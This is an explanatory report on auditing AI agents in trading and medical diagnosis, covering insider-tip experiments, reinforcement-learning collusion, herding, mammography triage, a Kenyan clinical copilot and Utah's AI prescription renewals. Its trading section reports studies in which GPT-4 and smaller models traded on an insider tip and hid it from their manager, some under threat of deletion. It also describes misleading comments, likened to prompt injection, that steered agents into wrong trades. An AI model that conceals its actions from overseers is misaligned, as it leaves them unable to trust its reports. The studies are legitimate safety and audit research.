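Professional investors still use AI agents mostly for research and to support human decisions. Some private investors let agents trade for them. In June 2026 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched accounts in which assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can place trades, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the user sets spending limits and that the agent can trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends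 on the price of something else). The agent can use either a separate portfolio or the user's main balance. Another Coinbase product, Agentic Wallets, lets users cap an agent's spending per session and the size of each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

These caps limit how much money the agent can use, but not why it trades or how closely its trades match those of other people's agents.

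Some trading agents are built on language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read text, such as news and their owner's instructions, and can trade without any training on markets. Other trading agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. They take in numbers, such as recent prices, and come to favour the actions that have earned the most. A written rule against insider dealing has no effect on these agents because they don't read text. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

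### A simulated trader with an insider tip

In 2023 Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would trade on inside information. The model played an investment manager at a fictional firm that was under pressure to perform. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and had to report any trade to its manager. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then kept it out of the report, although nobody had told it to lie.

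Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the model's probability of making the trade on the tip changed substantially with the researchers' instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades, although the pressure and the opportunity stayed the same. The experiment therefore showed that a model could trade on a tip and conceal it without being instructed to lie, but not how often trading agents in general would do so.

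Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, also argues that a false report is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. A program that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, with no plan to mislead anyone. GPT-4's outputs were also partly random, because the researchers used a setting that let the model pick less likely text fairly often. Once the model had left the tip out of one message, that message became part of the text it continued from.

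To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov repeated the scenario with two openly available models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The trade had already happened, and he tested whether the model would admit that it had received non-public information. He looked at the scores the model gave to the true and false answers before the software picked one, which removed the effect of chance.

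Both models favoured the false answer more when their instructions said that the manager did not know about the tip. The average difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence against the coin-toss explanation, since random answers would not depend on what the manager knew. But the difference varied greatly with the wording of the question. For Gemma it was 59 points with positive phrasing and 8 with negative phrasing, and for Qwen it was 25 points and 1 point.

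The models were also much more likely to follow a cover story they were given than to work one out themselves. Some prompts told the model to keep the gains and said that compliance staff would reverse the trade if they learned of the tip. Adding an explicit strategy of crediting public analysis raised the preference for the false answer by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. These are fairly small models, and Shkolnikov did not measure how often they would make the trade, so his results don't show whether newer models are more or less likely than GPT-4 to trade on a tip.

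In *When Agents Collude* (2026), other researchers vary the pressure on agents in the same scenario. In one version, missing the firm's target could lead to layoffs and the agent's own deletion. In another, the agent knows that regulators are watching closely. In two more, the agent has already refused to use the tip, in one case on ethical grounds and in the other mainly for fear of punishment, and faces the decision again. The researchers record the trade, the report and the answers to later questions separately, which is sensible because an agent could pass one test and fail another.

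An auditor can detect this kind of failure by examining a single agent. The tip, the order and the report all pass through that agent, so a complete action log would contain all three, and the auditor could compare what the agent read with what it told its manager. But the auditor has to try several wordings of a question, because one may reveal a strong tendency to conceal and another may miss it almost completely.

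### How trading agents can collude without communicating

Dou and colleagues studied a form of collusion that no single agent's log would reveal. They simulated a market in which two agents trained by reinforcement learning receive an asset's true value before anyone else. Each can profit by buying when the price is too low or selling when it is too high, but every purchase raises the price and so reduces the profit on later purchases.

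Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1. The researchers' formulas for competing and colluding traders then give these results, with the third row showing the most profitable way to break ranks:

| Behaviour | Shares bought | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $6.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $5.00 | $12,500 each |
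| One holds back, the other does not | 2,500 and 3,750 | $6.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Both agents earn more if both trade cautiously, but each could earn still more in the short run by trading more aggressively. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep to the cautious strategy, and competition authorities look for evidence of one. Dou and colleagues gave the agents no way to communicate and did not instruct them to cooperate.

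The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table that estimates how profitable every order size is in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the agent updates one of them:

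new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α is the weight given to the latest result (0.01 in the main experiments), and ρ is the weight given to future profits (0.95). At first the agent mostly tries order sizes at random, but over time it more often picks the size with the highest estimate.

The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and stopped only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million consecutive periods. Across a wide range of market conditions, the agents ended up trading less aggressively than competitors would, and earned more. The researchers measure the extra profit as

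Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of $12,000 each would give a Δ of 0.64.

The agents reached this result in two different ways. The first resembles a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until a suspicious price suggests that somebody has broken ranks:

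1. While both agents experiment, large orders look best, because they do well against an opponent who trades at random.
2. As the agents experiment less, both place large orders. Prices move sharply, profits fall, and so do the estimates for large orders.
3. Occasional experiments then reveal that small orders pay better after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Both agents switch to small orders in that situation, which keeps price movements moderate, so the situation repeats itself.
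4. After a sharp price movement, large orders still have the highest estimates. If one agent breaks ranks, the price moves sharply and both return to large orders for a while. The lost profits act as a punishment, although nobody designed it.

This works only if the price reveals how the other agent traded. There must be little random trading by other people, and many investors must respond to the price without trying to work out the asset's true value.

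Where prices are less informative, the agents collude through a shared learning bias, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity":

1. An agent places a large order, and other people happen to trade in the same direction. The price moves against the agent and it loses heavily.
2. Its estimate for large orders drops so far that it stops placing them. It therefore never gathers the results that would correct the estimate.
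3. When other people happen to trade in the opposite direction, a large order earns an unusually high profit and its estimate becomes too high. The agent then keeps placing large orders, and their ordinary results bring the estimate back down.
4. Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect and good luck does not. Both agents abandon large orders, and both earn more because the other has done the same.

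In both cases the agents' extra profits came at other investors' expense. Prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and an order of a given size moved the price more.

An auditor could read every number in one of these agents' tables, which can't usefully be done with a language model, and still find nothing wrong. The tables contain no reference to the other agent, the orders are small and within every limit, and an agent with the learning bias just looks cautious. To find the problem, the auditor would need to run the agents together and compare their profits with the competitive level. Forcing one agent to place large orders for a while could also help identify the cause, because agents with a price trigger should respond by trading more aggressively, while agents with the learning bias do not.

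### Objections to the collusion result

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, and they accept that earlier researchers might not count the learning bias as collusion. The dispute matters in law because enforcement usually depends on communication or shared intent, but it matters less to other investors, who get the same worse prices either way.

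One practical objection is that the agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years, and real markets would change long before then. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such agents in simulations, which can run through many periods quickly. This is only a partial answer, because the two agents in the experiment learned against each other, whereas rival firms would train theirs separately. It is unclear whether habits learned against a simulated opponent would still produce collusion against a real one.

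Newer algorithms may also learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms whose prices were set by algorithms. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they learned to punish undercutting severely enough to make it unprofitable for a firm to undercut its rival for one period. But demand in the model was completely predictable, which makes a rival's behaviour much easier to infer than in a noisy financial market.

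The main experiments had only two informed traders, and Dou and colleagues found that both kinds of collusion decreased when they added more. Their evidence of collusion is therefore most relevant to small, specialised markets where a few firms have better information than everyone else. The 2025 version is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

### When many agents make the same mistake

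Collusion benefits the agents that take part, but in a second kind of group failure the agents harm themselves as well. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, European Central Bank, May 2026) describes simulations in which investors decide whether to take their money out of a fund. If many leave at once, the fund may have to sell its investments at a loss, so each investor has to consider both the fund's health and what the others will do. Q-learning agents made the decision in some runs and language models in others.

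When the fund's investments carried some risk of default, all the Q-learning agents took their money out, even when the fund was healthy enough that they would have earned more by staying. The cause resembles the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found. Suppose staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.80, while leaving always pays $1. If an agent gives its latest result half the weight, a single default cuts its estimate of staying from $1.80 to $0.90. It then leaves every time, and can correct the estimate only if it happens to try staying again.

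The language models did not learn from past payments, so the default risk did not affect them in this way. They never left a healthy fund. When the fund was in middling health, leaving made sense only if others left too. In that case, identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Some left and some stayed, which made the total hard to predict. Anand and colleagues' *Ex Machina*, the longer working paper, reports that giving each model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health made their choices more consistent, because the estimate gave them a basis for choosing.

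An auditor who tested one Q-learning agent would see it avoid losses, but would need to know the fund's true health to recognise its withdrawals as excessive. Testing one language model would produce reasonable arguments for leaving the fund in one run and staying in the next. Neither test would show how much money would leave the fund at once, because that depends on how many other investors use similar agents.

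### Language models that read the same commentary

Language models disagreed in that simulation, but Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that models tended to herd when they had the same commentary to read. They first gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then subtracted the part of each decision explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and checked whether the remainders moved together.

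They did, and the effect was stronger for pairs of models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, which suggests that buying from several suppliers may protect a firm less than it expects. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical result is less certain than it looks.

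The effect of such correlation is easy to calculate. If each of N agents has an error with variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and the average correlation between any two errors is ρ̄, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ̄) × σ² / N + ρ̄ × σ².

Only the first part shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010 for their models. At those values, even a thousand agents would average out their errors only about as well as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

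Correlated agents can still improve a market when their information is good. In a simulated market with one asset, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents that all used one language model, and repeated this with three models. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as the number of AI agents increased, even when that value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90.

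Every agent then saw eight comments, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. The estimate was sound. When the true value jumped to 120, agents that accepted the comments calculated a value below 100 and sold an asset they should have bought. When only AI agents traded, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 42% moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for the Gemini model. With neutral comments, the figure was 100% for all three.

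This was a severe test because the comments told agents to trade on the lower value, which is closer to a prompt injection than to ordinary bad news. Each condition had only three runs, and the simulated market had no experienced investors looking for a bargain.

Ross and colleagues conclude that no current audit would detect the danger. That is true of an audit that uses ordinary commentary, under which every order pushed the price the right way. But an auditor who tried the misleading comments on a single agent would see it sell at the wrong time. The auditor could not see how many other agents would read the same comments and also sell, and that number determines whether one customer loses money or the whole market falls.

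The two studies of language models are compatible. The models split in the fund simulation because nothing in the prompt favoured either answer, and they moved together in the market simulation because the comments strongly favoured one direction. The risk of herding therefore depends on what the agents read as well as on the models behind them. An agent that behaves unpredictably on a quiet day may act like the others in a crisis, when they all read the same headlines.

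### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Real markets have many assets, traders with different goals, and people who profit from correcting other traders' mistakes. Firms also give their agents different data, instructions and limits. This variety should weaken herding, particularly if the agents' prompts also differ. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a market stress test in which shared prompts made agents' actions more alike. Agents running on the same model may still make correlated errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a common argument for trusting markets, that individual errors cancel out, assumes the errors are independent.

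*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulations as a way to generate hypotheses and finds no studies of the combined effect of large numbers of AI agents on a market. Live contests, in which agents trade small amounts of real money, would fill only part of this gap. They can show whether agents make a profit, break their instructions or choose the same trades. But because the agents' orders are usually too small to move prices, contests cannot show whether those trades would destabilise a market if millions of people used the same agents.

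Automated traders can fail together. Ross and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when algorithms with similar rules helped to erase nearly $1 trillion in share value before prices quickly recovered. Those algorithms were not language models. To measure herding among today's agents, researchers would need to know which orders came from agents and which model each agent used, and ordinary price data contain neither.

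Ross and colleagues propose checking how closely different agents' decisions match, in addition to testing each agent separately. Supervisors could do this before a crash happens by sending the same scenarios, some containing false news, to several firms' agents and comparing the orders they would place. This would need the firms' cooperation, and it would not reveal price-trigger collusion, which appears only when agents trade against each other repeatedly. Market-wide kill switches could limit the damage from herding, but collusion might never move prices sharply enough to trigger one.

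## Diagnosis: AI that clears mammograms and a language model that checks clinicians

An auditor has to judge a diagnostic AI system while many of its failures are still unknown. A trading loss appears in the accounts the same day, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years, and some missed diseases are never discovered.

In Germany, software from the Berlin company Vara sorts mammograms from breast cancer screening. In September 2026 Vara announced that the software had received European certification to report some mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. In Kenya, a language model at the Penda Health chain of clinics checks clinicians' notes and warns of possible mistakes. The model can only advise, unlike the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

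Vara's software is an image classifier that takes in images and returns a score. Unlike a language-model agent, it doesn't plan steps or follow written instructions, so prompt injection is not a concern. The same scan should also get the same score every time. But once the software can report a scan as normal on its own, its score determines whether any doctor sees that scan.

### How a threshold decides which scans nobody reads

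The model scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Examinations below a chosen threshold count as normal, and the rest go to radiologists.

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Here, "flagged" means that a radiologist reads the scan.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and 600 of them have cancer, or six per 1,000, which is close to the German rate. A program that marked every scan normal would be right 99.4% of the time and miss all 600 cancers, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. These invented thresholds show the choice a programme faces:

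| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans nobody reads | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 50% | 49,706 | 6 |
| Middle | 98% | 60% | 59,652 | 12 |
| High | 95% | 75% | 74,580 | 30 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one saves radiologists from reading about 25,000 more examinations but misses 24 more cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists do with the time and how many of those cancers they would have missed themselves. The same result can also seem better or worse depending on how it is worded. The twelve women whose cancers the software misses at the middle threshold account for one in 5,000 unread scans, but one in 50 cancers.

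### What the German study measured

The main evidence comes from PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 463,094 women had mammograms at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and analyses the 461,818 with complete records. Bunk is Vara's co-founder and chief technology officer.

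In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. During the study, each of the 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it.

The viewer was set to tag roughly the least suspicious 60% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look if a radiologist judged the examination normal. The examinations in between had no label. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal.

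After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other reader might have caught some of them.

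The adjustment matters because scans were not assigned to the groups at random. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left the control group with more than its share of cancers. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. A check with a pretend intervention suggested that the new method had removed the bias. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read a scan, also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives its rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

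Finding more cancers does not always help patients. More than half of the increase in PRAIM was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Some of the women may therefore have had treatment they did not need.

The most relevant result for software that works alone is that radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged normal, or about one in every 5,800 scans. Those were 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study.

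Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read those scans. The AI group would have missed 20 cancers, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. It would have recalled 15% fewer women, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. But this compares using two features together, the safety net and leaving scans unread, with using no AI. A programme that used the safety net and kept radiologists reading every scan would have found the 20 cancers as well. The real benefit of leaving scans unread is the time saved, but doing so would have missed those cancers.

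### Certification to work alone

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received Class IIb certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation to report clearly normal screening examinations without a radiologist's review. The company described this as a world first for breast imaging. In October 2025, it had received a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader alongside a human reader.

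The company's press release confirms what the certificate allows, but not what evidence supported it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software, and that PRAIM tested radiologists working with AI, not AI clearing scans alone, as the certificate now allows. The calculation about unread scans comes closest to testing that use, but it assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining scans as they did in the study. With fewer easy scans to read, they might do better or worse.

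The software can close a case as normal, but every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist, and the certificate does not cover women who come in with symptoms. Adoption depends on national guidelines, and the chief executive of Vara said in a post that programmes would not start using it "tomorrow".

Vara has also built a monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks each site's equipment and daily performance signals. If a signal moves outside its limits, the site returns to having radiologists read every mammogram. This is a hard limit, but it can respond only to problems that appear in the signals. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of such devices from August 2028. This overstates the human role, because ATMON is a program that monitors another program, though radiologists do take over when a signal leaves its limits.

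### Why missed cancers are hard to count

When radiologists read every scan, they find some of the cancers that the software missed. Once they stop reading the scans it labels normal, those cancers are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

An interval cancer is a cancer that appears between two screening rounds. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* counted 739 cancers found at screening and 208 interval cancers in 129,385 examinations at one Norwegian hospital between 2008 and 2018. That is about two interval cancers for every seven found at screening. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, but its results on interval cancers need two to three years of follow-up.

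Those results could considerably lower the software's measured sensitivity. If the women in PRAIM develop interval cancers in the Norwegian proportion, there will be about 810 such cancers. If the software had tagged half of those women's scans as normal, its misses would rise from 45 to 450 and its sensitivity would fall from 98% to 88%. However, radiologists also missed these additional cancers, some of which would not have been visible at screening, so leaving the scans unread would not have caused those misses. PRAIM therefore gives a better estimate of the added harm of removing the radiologist than of the total number of cancers the software misses.

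Published sensitivities are hard to compare for the same reason. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, includes six studies that reported AI error rates or sensitivity. Two counted only cancers found at screening, while four also counted interval cancers over 12 or 24 months. The same software would usually appear more sensitive in the first two, because a cancer that nobody noticed at screening would not count against it.

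The product may also have changed by the time the missing results arrive. Vara updated its software ten times during PRAIM and replaced the AI models three times, so a three-year follow-up would measure models that clinics no longer use.

Changes at the clinic can also affect how many cancers the software misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where its results did not influence care. The live data differed from the earlier data, and the threshold needed recalibrating. If a new scanner lowered every score slightly, an unchanged threshold would clear more scans. In the table above, that could mean moving from the middle row to the bottom one. Radiologists would have fewer scans to read, which might look like an improvement,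 and nobody would notice the 18 additional missed cancers.

A monitor could quickly spot a jump in the share of scans marked normal, but a rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year. At the study's rates, the software would clear nearly 14,000 of them, including two or so with a cancer that a radiologist could have found. If the software cleared twice as many women with such cancers, the site would find about two fewer cancers out of 150, far less than the ordinary variation from year to year.

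A programme could ask radiologists to read a random 5% of the cleared scans, but at a single site they would find one missed cancer about every eight years. Across a programme that cleared a million scans a year, reading 5% would find about nine missed cancers a year, enough to detect a large change eventually. But pooling the sites could hide a fault that affected only one site's scanner.

### A language model that checks clinicians in Kenya

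Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect "on any other day", and credited a warning from an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they provide much of Kenya's primary care without a doctor present.

Penda built the tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It works in the background of a visit:

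1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next part.
2. The software sends the record so far to the model, with Penda's instructions and a summary of treatment guidelines.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion.
4. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the clinician may open. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then carry on without changing anything.

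Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave it to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated the records from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

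During the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are high partly because raters counted any clinically meaningful fault, such as a missing secondary diagnosis or follow-up plan.

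The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have come from better notes rather than better care. Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. Of those treated with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the records.

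When many clinicians used AI Consult at once, its answers arrived too late to help, a fault that Penda's tests had missed. Penda discovered the delay by watching clinicians at work and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also complained that the advice kept changing during a visit.

### The randomised trial and the harms it looked for

A larger study to measure patients' health followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

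The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

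Expert reviewers again judged the written diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI Consult. Given both studies, the tool probably improves clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but any short-term benefit to patients is probably small.

In the first study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports. Reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk, but in three the AI had failed to suggest a safer course, including for a pregnant patient who received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The randomised trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and reviewers judged that none were related to the AI.

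By the 3/n rule, finding no harms related to the tool among 4,693 patients puts the rate below about one in 1,560. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that limit would still allow about 250 serious harms annually, and it holds only if the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that comparing rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

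The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewing alerts can't reveal warnings that the tool failed to give, so an auditor also has to check the visits it approved. When Korom and colleagues did this, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, compared with 46.2% of those that ended in red. A green tick therefore indicates a lower risk of error, but it is far from an assurance that the diagnosis is right.

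### Human readers also miss disease and disagree

These failure rates should be compared with those of real radiologists and clinicians, not a perfect doctor. In the study of Google's software, researchers followed women for 39 months after 115,973 mammograms. The AI had flagged 54.1% of the cancers eventually diagnosed, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The human was slightly better at clearing healthy women, with a specificity of 95.2% against 94.3%. Both look worse than PRAIM's early figures would suggest because long follow-up counts cancers that neither could have seen.

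Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In the first Penda study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether the diagnosis contained an error scored 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At the study's error rates, they agreed on about 67% of visits, compared with about 56% expected by chance. An auditor who relied on one physician per visit would get quite different lists of failures from different physicians. Averages over thousands of visits are more dependable, provided the raters are equally strict with both groups.

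Comparing average error rates leaves out one advantage of human readers. Two radiologists have different training and habits, so one can catch what the other misses, whereas a single model misses the same kinds of cases at every site. Unlike the shared errors of trading agents, these errors would build up slowly and would not show up in price movements.

### When clinicians rely on AI too much or too little

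Human review protects patients only if the reviewer keeps paying attention, and PRAIM contains a possible sign that attention slipped. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 scans in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the AI group's scans instead of 20. Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on an unlabelled one.

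This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. But the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags than the control group did, which less careful readers would be unlikely to do. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the viewer, so the evidence is weak. A programme planning to leave scans unread would still be wise to use the control group's higher figure, because if the tag did make readers less careful, the AI group's 20 cancers understate what the software missed.

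Showing an AI's output only after the clinician has decided can reduce over-reliance. Vara's safety net alerts radiologists at that point, so it cannot influence their first reading. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Until the follow-up results arrive, nobody knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

At Penda, the more obvious problem was that clinicians relied on the tool too little. In the randomised trial, they fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that the experts reviewed, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. In the first study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. The clinician may not have seen them, because the alerts did not appear reliably in the early weeks. A young adult with chest pain, whose clinician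 did not have the tool, also died. The model had been checking that visit silently for comparison and had also raised red alerts.

Penda cut the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert from 35–40% to 20% by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left these alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. This pressure helps when the advice is good, but it also makes it harder for clinicians to reject the few alerts that are wrong.

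Agweyu and colleagues warn that steady reliance on AI could erode clinicians' own skills over time, and cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Skills may instead have improved at Penda, where the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but did not fall among those without it. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid mistakes, or only to write notes that draw fewer red responses. Penda could find out which by hiding the alerts for a few weeks and having physicians examine the same patients independently.

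## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the FDA's proposal for generative AI devices

The AI tool at Penda can only advise clinicians, but an AI agent in Utah is allowed to renew prescriptions itself. The state is letting a telehealth company, Doctronic, test the agent in three stages. In the last stage, most renewals will go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico, calls this the first known American effort to rely on AI alone for renewals. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for views on how much evidence such systems should need.

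### What the agent checks and what it may do

In Utah, only licensed professionals may normally authorise a prescription renewal. The state agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft.

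A patient asks for a renewal on Doctronic's website, and the process then has five steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, from which the agent reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
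4. The agent asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The agent must also hand over cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest that the drug is causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

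The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It may renew only drugs on an approved list, which has 192 entries according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The list includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

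A list like this can be a hard limit if an ordinary program checks every renewal against it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions "hard stops" that prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It also says that an outside security test found potential weaknesses when users behaved in hostile ways, but that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

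The fourth step is harder to enforce from outside. The agent depends on what patients tell it, and a patient on a blood thinner may not think to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, unless the agent asks. An auditor could see from the conversation log which questions the agent asked, but not how the patient would have answered the ones it left out.

### 250 patients in total

Doctors review fewer of the agent's decisions as the pilot goes on:

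| Stage | Patients | What doctors review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Sources differ on how many prescriptions doctors would check in the first stage. Becker's Hospital Review reports that they would check the first 250 in each class of medication. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, also gives 250 patients. The agreement is the better evidence, so 250 is the total across all classes.

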